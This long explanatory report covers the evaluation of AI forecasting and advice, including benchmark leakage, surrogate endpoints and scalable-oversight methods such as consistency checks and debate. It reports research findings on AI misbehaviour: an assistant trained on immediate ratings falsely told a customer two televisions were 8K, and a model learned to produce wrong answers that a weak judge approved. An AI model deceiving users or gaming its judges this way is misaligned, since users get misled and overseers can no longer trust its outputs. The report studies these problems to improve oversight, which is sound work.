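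The human score on the market questions rests on just 57 resolved questions from a single day in July 2024, according to a reanalysis of the published data by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*. Although none of the superforecasters' forecasts had changed, their published market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because harder new questions had shifted the whole scale.

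Forecasters on ForecastBench can also see the market's probability, or price, for each market question, so a system could look skilled just by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price exactly would have scored about 70.9. A buyer who wants forecasts on questions that no market covers should therefore ask how well the system forecasts without market prices.

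Live tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid some of these problems, because humans and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates the AI team's score by dividing the probability the team gave to what happened by the professionals' probability, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by 100. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20.03, meaning it typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual result than the professionals did. For spring 2026, Metaculus reports a score of −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team's wins were often larger.

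*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following tournament (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the score doesn't show who was really ahead. If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points and scores varied as they did in the spring, detecting it would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 tournaments of that size.

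Other results favor AI more clearly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the author's meeting with a company founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Profits are good evidence of an advantage over the market, but people whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it.

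### When almost everyone missed in the same direction

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

| Forecast | Result |
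|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |

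Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than those of most experts. The results show conclusively that the forecast numbers were wrong, and expertise could not rescue a plan that assumed 32%. The results also exposed a mistake in method that anyone can check. Todd had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, but on the curve that progress had been following, it was as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who made the same mistake have good reason to revise their other predictions too.

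The results are much less clear about who forecasts well. Faster progress pushed nearly all of these measures in the same direction, so the misses are close to a single event. Eight forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as only about 1.2 independent ones. Suppose a skilled forecaster had a 70% chance of expecting fast progress, while someone guided by temperament was equally likely to expect fast or slow. Expecting fast progress is then evidence of skill with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and the ratio stays near 1.4 however many benchmarks the person named. A company leader who always predicts rapid progress would have scored very well in this period and might score very badly in the next.

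Todd also explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. That can be a sensible forecast even though it would miss if either trend continued.

A forecaster's score also depends on which outcomes are checked. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, underestimated AI revenue, but Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends in the length of task AI can complete with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the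 benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Some forecasters may therefore have been too cautious about benchmarks and revenue, while others were too bold about ordinary work.

### Leaks, early answers and forecasts that change the result

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test on the past. In a backtest, they try to limit a system to what was known on some earlier date and ask it about events since then. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways for the answers to leak in:

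- The choice of question can reveal the answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can deduce that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the testers already have an answer. In one data set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason.
- Search engines don't reliably exclude later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.
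- A model may know about events after its official training cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the correct date of a November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when told that its cutoff was November. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a possible visit.

Even a small leak of answers can distort a forecasting score. A system with a true Brier score of 0.117 would score about 0.105 if it had access to the answers to 10% of the questions. That difference equals most of the improvement the best models made in the year to October 2025.

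Forecast accuracy alone may not reveal whether a model predicted an outcome or remembered it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines models that read central-bank statements to help predict the economy. A model trained on later text can remember that inflation rose after 2021 instead of inferring it from the statements, and economic series are too short for accuracy comparisons to show the difference. The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet.

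Live tests have a different weakness, because the questions that resolve soonest are not typical. Suppose a tester asks whether each of 100 events will happen within ten years, and 40 do. After one year, five have happened and the other 95 are still open. If the tester scores only the resolved questions, a forecaster who gave every event a 90% chance gets an almost perfect 0.01. Scored on all 100 after ten years, the same forecaster gets 0.49, far worse than someone who always says 50%. Testers should set a scoring date in advance and score every question due by then. They also need questions with long horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that the resolved ForecastBench questions skew toward the shortest horizons.

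Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Harford points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. Suppose an AI system gives an 80% chance that a hospital will run out of beds, and the managers respond by opening another ward. The shortage never happens, so the system gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 for a useful warning. A published forecast that a bank will fail could instead cause a run that makes the bank fail. For a fair test, evaluators can keep forecasts sealed until the questions resolve. They can also ask for the probability if nobody acts, but once somebody does, they can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

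### When a track record should overrule an expert

Suppose an AI system gives a merger an 80% chance of approval, and a specialist in competition law gives it 20%. The system's average score over thousands of questions is only partly relevant, because specialists may disagree with it mainly where it is weak. The best evidence is what happened in earlier disagreements of the same kind, as it is when experts override a formula. Suppose there were 60, all with the same two forecasts. If the event happened in 45 of them, the system would have a Brier score of 0.19 and the specialists 0.49 (lower is better), so the system's forecast should normally prevail. If it happened in 30, both would score 0.34, and a forecast of 50%, halfway between them, would have scored 0.25.

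An AI system's track record should take precedence over an expert's judgment when the system made its forecasts before the events, the questions resembled the present one in subject and time horizon, and enough of them were independent. The exception is when the expert knows something specific that the system missed, such as a court ruling that morning. In that case, someone should confirm the ruling, give it to the system and ask for a new forecast. If the forecast doesn't change and the ruling clearly matters, the expert's forecast is better.

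A forecaster's record in one subject is a poor guide to their accuracy in another. Superforecasters came closer than virologists to the result of the biology laboratory trial, yet they were among the worst at predicting AI progress. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased, which an overall score would hide. Accuracy also varies with the type of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse when asked what would happen if some other event occurred first. Newer systems may have improved, and the institute is preparing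 another test.

Longer horizons can turn an error too small to notice into a large one. Suppose the true risk of a financial crisis is 2% in each quarter, and a system forecasts 1%. On quarterly questions, the error worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001, and detecting it would take about 6,100 independent questions. But if the quarters are independent, a 1% quarterly risk means a 33% chance of at least one crisis over ten years, while a 2% risk means a 55% chance. A system with an excellent record on quarterly questions could therefore still badly underestimate the risk over a decade.

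## Acting before the outcome is known

A city that adopts an AI system's design for a job training program may need ten years to learn whether the program raised people's earnings, but it has to set next year's budget now. Until the outcome arrives, the city has to rely on early signs. Before deciding, it should take four steps:

1. Name the final outcome and the date when someone will measure it, for example average earnings in the tenth year after people join.
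2. List what it could observe sooner, including signs of harm.
3. Check how well each sign has predicted the final outcome in earlier programs.
4. Write down which results would shrink or end the program, and who will make that decision.

Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, help identify the signs worth watching. Suppose a forecaster gives the program a 75% chance of raising long-term earnings if employment is up by at least five percentage points after 18 months, and a 30% chance otherwise. The 18-month employment figure could then change the city's decision. If the two forecasts were 55% and 50%, the figure probably wouldn't be worth waiting for.

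The forecasts must also be consistent with each other. If the forecaster thinks the sign has a 50% chance of appearing, the program's overall chance of success must be 52.5%, halfway between 75% and 30%. If the forecaster instead puts it at 70%, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. After 18 months, the city can score the forecast of the sign with a proper scoring rule, years before it can score the forecast of earnings.

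Such forecasts can fail if people start targeting the early indicator instead of the long-term outcome. For example, if staff place participants in temporary jobs just before the 18-month survey, employment will rise but long-term earnings may not.

### A proxy that improved while patients died

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for using an early sign as a proxy outcome in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once doctors know how a patient's proxy has changed over time, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not change their estimate of the risk of the final outcome. For example, patients with the same blood pressure history should have the same risk of a stroke, whether or not they took the drug being tested. If the drug also raises the risk in some other way, blood pressure fails the test, even if it predicts strokes very well in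 people who take no drug. Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out that the criterion is hard to verify.

The best-known failure of a proxy involved heart attack survivors. Those with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppressed the extra beats. Many doctors thought it obvious that the drugs would save lives. In one US survey, about half of the cardiologists who responded gave such patients some kind of antiarrhythmic drug.

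The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief. Enrollment began at 27 centers in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The patients had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the study drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient and recorded the heartbeat. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75%), and only these patients continued. They were then randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Everyone in the drug group had already improved on the proxy.

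The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. Over an average of 10 months, 56 of 730 patients taking these drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), according to *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The researchers stopped the moricizine part in August 1991, also because of excess deaths. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* (2011) cites an estimate that, at their peak in the late 1980s, such drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States.

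The result clearly outweighs the earlier expert support, because the trial measured deaths directly and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The result applies most directly to patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended it too readily to people with other heart conditions. The experts' support may also have been less independent than it looked. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the drug industry's financial interests heavily biased the evidence in this case.

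*Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015), an article by the cardiologist John Hampton for the James Lind Library, describes an earlier warning from a 1980 trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. Serious arrhythmias became less common, but 9 of the 48 patients taking the drug died, compared with 1 of 47 taking a placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time. The researchers attributed the difference to chance, partly because they had not listed death as an outcome beforehand. Several journals rejected the paper, and it was not published until 1993. A rule written in advance, such as "pause and look at other trials if deaths differ by more than five", would have prompted the researchers to investigate.

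The same proxy also contributed to a false rejection. Hampton's group lost interest in beta blockers, another type of heart drug, after finding they had little effect on arrhythmias. A Norwegian trial published in 1981 then found that one of them, timolol, reduced deaths after heart attacks.

### Combining several early signs

Using several early measures makes it less likely that all of them will miss an important effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to combine them into one prediction of a long-term outcome. It needs an experiment that recorded the early measures, and older records of other people that include both the early measures and the long-term outcome. The researchers then:

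1. use the older records to fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measures and people's starting characteristics;
2. apply the formula to everyone in the experiment;
3. subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average for the treated group.

The difference is the estimated long-term effect. In the simplest version, it is the sum of the program's effects on the early measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight in the formula.

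The key assumption is that the program affects the long-term outcome only through the measures taken together, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set. The formula must also hold for the people in the experiment, who may differ from those in the older records.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job training program from the 1980s, using a randomized trial that had followed people for nine years. They treated the Riverside site as the new experiment and three other sites as the older records. Over the nine years, the Riverside program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The index predicted 6.1 points from the first six quarters of data. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the program's early benefit faded.

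This is an impressive match, but Athey and colleagues already knew the nine-year result. The index predicted only 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 4.2 with three. A city using the method for the first time would not know how many quarters were enough. The researchers therefore propose building a library of indices that have worked in past studies.

Their checks also show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no clear sign that the program affected employment in ways the index did not capture, but the formula from the other sites did not fit Riverside perfectly. Without the assumption that the program acts only through the early measures, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

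Other tests give mixed results. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared the index with the results of nine long-running trials in developing countries. On average it underestimated the benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because important measures were missing. They suggest treating it as a reasonable lower bound, but that seems too generous for any single program, because an index that underestimates on average can still overestimate in some cases. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes one cause of overestimates. If people in the older records received further help later, the formula may count the benefits of that help as effects of their early success.

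Technology companies have the most experience with such predictions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 Netflix experiments to compare predictions from 14 days of data with the results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, though agreement was easier to reach because most of the changes had no significant effect. If Netflix had relied on the predictions, it would have launched 65% of the changes that the 63-day results would have led it to launch, and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

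Zhang and colleagues conclude that the faster tests are probably worth the missed improvements. Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for them, and cutting each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. A government choosing one pension system can't make up for a mistake by running more experiments.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse, but they knew of clear cases. When Facebook removed some quality controls from the feeds of a random group of users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years. The specialists also generally agreed that an index works well only for changes similar to those it was built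 on. This seriously limits its use for novel AI recommendations, which have the fewest close precedents.

### How a missing effect can reverse the answer

The index can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the city's training program improves both early measures, but some participants leave college to join, and nobody records this.

| Route to earnings in year ten | Effect of the program | Value of each point | Average effect per participant |
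|---|---|---|---|
| Employment after 18 months | 10 points higher | $40 | +$400 |
| Score on a skills test | 2 points higher | $100 | +$200 |
| Surrogate index | | | +$600 |
| Leaving college (not measured) | 9 points higher | −$100 | −$900 |
| True effect | | | −$300 |

The index predicts a gain of $600 a year, but the program costs the average participant $300 a year. A larger experiment would make the index's estimate more precise without correcting this error.

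Expert judgment is useful here because a specialist may know of an effect that the index omits. If a college adviser warns that participants will drop out, the city can count withdrawals during the first year and add them to the index. If it can't measure them, it can at least work out how large the missing effect would have to be to change the decision. In this case, an omitted loss of more than $600 per participant would outweigh the predicted gain.

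### When waiting beats acting

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the program has a 60% chance of working. Success is worth $100 million, and failure costs $120 million because the city has closed its old program and can't easily reopen it. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120, or $12 million. The 60% is also above the earlier rule's acceptance threshold of 120 ÷ (120 + 100), or about 55%, but that rule compares accepting now only with rejecting now.

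The city could instead spend 4 on a one-year pilot and adopt the program only if an early sign appears. Suppose the sign appears for 80% of programs that work and 20% of those that don't, and the delay reduces the value of success from 100 to 90. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 90 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 120 − 4

or about 30, so it is clearly better than acting now. If a factory is about to close and its workers need help immediately, delay may cost much more. Acting now becomes the better choice when a year's delay costs more than about 47.

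Keeping the decision reversible can be worth more than running a pilot. If the city keeps its old program ready to restart, so that failure costs only 15, acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 15, or 54. Even a pilot that was never wrong would be worth only 50. Without the old program in reserve, the city's best option is worth about 30, so it should be willing to pay up to about 24 to keep that program ready.

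The city can often commit in stages. It could start in a tenth of its districts, use short contracts and expand only if the signs it listed appear. Failure at that stage would cost roughly a tenth as much. Choosing the first districts at random would make the first stage a randomized trial. That trial has to include enough people to detect the harms that would end the program, which the city can check using the earlier calculation of trial size.

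A small first stage can still miss effects that appear only at full scale. For example, local employers may have jobs for 200 graduates but not for 20,000. The people who run the program also gain an interest in continuing it, so someone else should decide whether it has met the conditions for expansion. Some actions, such as publishing sensitive data, can't be undone, so the evidence for them has to come beforehand.

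### Training AI on simulated consequences

AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model to give advice. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a model can earn high ratings by making people too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a shopping assistant. As training on immediate ratings continued, customers became more satisfied while the quality of their purchases fell. One model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two sets were 8K, when neither was.

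Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. After the assistant gives its advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater then judges the advice. The assistant's claims don't enter the simulation of the outcome, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating how good a product is.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people, who chose among fictional products and later learned whether their purchase met their needs.

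| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differed, so the developers could not have learned from them that one assistant was much worse. The differences in the other results are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment covered simple purchases, and the assistants were small models that are now old.

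A more serious objection is that the simulator may be wrong. During training, a single language model simulated the customer, the rater and the outside world. Simulating the shop was relatively easy because a table listed every product's features, so the simulator only had to report whether the chosen television had 8K resolution. No such table exists for the effects of a training program over ten years. If the simulator left out the students who quit college, raters would approve the harmful program and the model would learn to recommend it.

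Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes. That removes one reason to mislead users, but the mistakes remain, and the assistant could still learn to steer users toward choices whose results the simulator overrates. Developers can look for such errors by running the simulator on old decisions whose results they know, provided the results were not in its training data. For advice that takes a decade to show results, they will have few cases to test, and conditions may have changed since those decisions were made.

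## Overseeing advice that no outcome will ever test

For some advice, outcomes will never clearly show whether it was right. In an invented example, a government asks an AI system how to keep its state pension affordable. The system recommends raising the pension age from 66 to 69 over 12 years. It predicts that most people affected will stay in work and that the change will save 1% of national income a year by 2045. It also calls this the fairest way to close the pension funding gap.

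In 2045 the government will know what it spends on pensions, but not what it would have spent if it had kept the pension age at 66. Suppose the system also predicts that 45% of people aged 66 to 68 will be working by then, and 45% are. The reform added 20 percentage points if 25% would have been working anyway, but only 5 if 40% would have been. The forecast is correct in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the reform achieved.

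A randomized trial would normally settle whether advice is right, but a country considering whether to save money by raising the retirement age three years has only one national budget and one labor market, and it can't run its history twice. A company deciding whether to merge with a rival has the same difficulty. People also disagree about the goal, so even a complete record of both futures would not settle whether the saving is worth three years of retirement.

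### Breaking the advice into claims

Overseers can still test parts of the advice. It helps to separate its factual claims, its causal claims about what the reform would change, and its value judgments.

| Claim in the pension advice | Kind | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual workers die four years younger than office workers | Factual | Death records |
| The saving is 1% of national income if employment rises as predicted | Factual | A second team repeating the calculation |
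| A higher pension age will keep most people in work | Causal | Results of similar reforms elsewhere |
| Few people will move to disability benefits instead | Causal | The same reforms, and officials who handle claims |
| It is fair to ask manual workers to wait | Value | No test |

The causal claims are the hardest to test, but other countries may provide outcome evidence. If a country phased in a higher pension age by date of birth, researchers can compare people born just before and just after a cutoff. The two groups are otherwise nearly alike, so a jump in employment between them is probably due to the reform. The result may not carry over to a country with fewer jobs for older people.

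Some experimental evidence supports breaking up a dispute in this way. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked together to reduce their disagreements to simple points that a judge could verify, which improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. The researchers could measure accuracy only because their questions had known answers, and the pension question as a whole does not have one.

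People also make mistakes when they check a claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a check done correctly passes a false claim 20% of the time, people do the check incorrectly 10% of the time, and a check done incorrectly always passes the claim. A false claim then passes one check 28% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) and three independent checks about 2% of the time.

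Small doubts about many claims can add up to a large doubt about the advice. If the advice depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. The list of claims may also be incomplete. If nobody mentions that grandparents who stay in work can't look after small children, nobody will check how many parents would have to cut their hours.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

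An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes tell that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, which can't happen. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

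Suppose the pension adviser gives a 70% chance that the fund will be in surplus in 2045 and, in a separate session, a 45% chance that it will not. The two add up to 115%. If the adviser treated its probabilities as fair prices, someone could sell it a bet on each outcome, each paying $1 if it wins, for a total of $1.15 and then pay out exactly $1 whatever happened.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this kind of guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency and applied it to ten logical rules. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the measure is

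inconsistency = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. For the pension forecasts it is about 0.024, well above the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. More consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including one about conditional probabilities, but other rules gave little indication of accuracy.

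Andrews and Sarkar (2026) later found a similar pattern in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, which asked 15 models about stock returns. Inconsistency varied about a hundredfold across the models and Brier scores only from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by either measure gave largely the same order. Irrelevant details in the question could make one model's forecasts about ten times as inconsistent. A government could therefore repeat its request for pension advice, changing only which party the question says is in power. If the recommendation changed, something other than the economics would be affecting it.

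If a system's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Consistency is much weaker evidence that the answers are right. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Likewise, a system that overestimates how many older people will keep working could make the same mistake in every related answer and pass every consistency check.

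Simple checks are also becoming easy to pass. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two of them. If nearly every system passes a check, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Forcing answers to agree doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy some of the consistency rules, accuracy did not improve. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), one method removed every inconsistency the researchers measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Training a model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them worked better, improving the Brier score by 9.3% and reducing inconsistency by 82% to 90%. When the model couldn't see the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The best next step for an overseer who finds a contradiction is to examine the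 reasons behind each answer.

### Debate between AI systems

An overseer can also judge a debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers over several rounds and the overseer, who knows less than they do, picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

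In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters had the text, and software confirmed that their quotations were genuine. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges with strong views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical. This setup is closer to the pension case, since officials will have strong views too. Both groups improved by about 7 percentage points after a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged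 for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

| Accuracy of human judges, before and after help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: unseen stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues: COVID-19 claims | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues: new technologies | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate beat a single adviser in all three studies, but judges still made mistakes. In the last study, where guessing would have been right half the time, the debate group had roughly 90 judges, and the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%.

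The quotations may explain much of the very good result with unseen stories, because they gave judges facts they lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over having the judges answer alone.

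*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation of when a critic helps a judge. On programming and logic problems, a critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of AI models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an organization could test for both conditions on questions with known answers before relying on a debate.

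Debate may also make an AI judge harder to fool during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge approved. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The researchers had to limit the length of critiques, because without a limit the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more.

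*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems were as persuasive with false claims as with true ones when the listener was unsure. An official who has no idea how older workers will respond to a reform is such a listener.

In the pension case, debate is most useful for claims that officials can look up. For example, one debater might cite a foreign reform after which few people claimed disability benefits, and the other might reply that the country had tightened its eligibility rules in the same year. There is no reference answer for whether the reform is fair to manual workers, so nobody can measure how accurately a judge decides that question. A debate can still show officials which groups would lose and by how much.

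### Asking specialists only what is wrong

Sometimes nobody knows which answer is right, but several people can each rule one out. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments. For each multiple-choice question, the evaluator picks an option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is correct. The evaluator then learns either the right answer or one wrong option.

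Take the questions for which the evaluator knows only a wrong option. Let K be the number of options, and let q be the share of these questions on which the AI system avoided the option the specialist had ruled out. Then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are 300 such questions with four options each, and the system chose the ruled-out option on 30 of them. Then q is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The formula works because the specialist ruled out one of the three wrong options at random on each question, so each error the system makes has a one-in-three chance of being detected. Thirty detected errors therefore suggest about 90 errors in total, which is 30% of the questions.

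The estimate is less precise than one from full answers. At 70% accuracy, the evaluator needs about 3.9 times as many questions, so these 300 give about the same precision as 78 with full answers, and the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 80%. The option also has to be chosen at random, because if specialists ruled out only absurd options that the system would never choose, its estimated accuracy would be close to 100%.

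The government could use this method on past cases, for example to test whether the system can identify the main reason pension costs rose in a particular country. A demographer might rule out longer lives, and a labor economist might rule out early retirement. Testing many such cases would measure the system's accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether the proposed reform is sound. The method can't determine whether to raise the pension age, raise taxes or cut benefits, because the best option depends partly on values.

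### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Forecasters can't be scored in the usual way on a question whose answer nobody will observe. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring to give them a reason to try hard on such questions. Each forecaster predicts the median estimate of another group of skilled forecasters, who work separately, and closer predictions score better. If the other group is careful and well informed, a good way to predict its median is to work out the true answer.

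This can fail when both groups are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose they estimate how much a higher pension age raises employment among people aged 66 to 68. Most of them have read an influential study that puts the effect at 12 percentage points. One forecaster has found an error in it and believes the effect is 4 points. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median, and she expects that median to be 12, she expects a penalty of 64 for answering honestly, which she can avoid by repeating the study's estimate. If everyone repeats that estimate, the two groups will agree almost perfectly on a wrong answer and receive excellent scores.

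The danger is probably greater when the forecasters are AI systems, because even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 83 confident errors by one AI judge with the median verdict of three others. The median was the same wrong answer in 82 cases, so scoring by agreement would have rewarded nearly all of these errors.

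Agreement can still help choose which systems to examine further. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to shortlist AI judges but notes that only independent expert grading can show whether the judges' scores follow expert judgment. An organization that uses reciprocal scoring should also ask forecasters for their private estimates and reward anyone who finds an error that others confirm.

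### Trust carried over from testable tasks

These checks still leave parts of the advice untested, and for those parts overseers may rely on the system's general record. If the pension adviser has correctly answered 95% of the economic questions that people could check, they may be tempted to trust its other answers almost as much.

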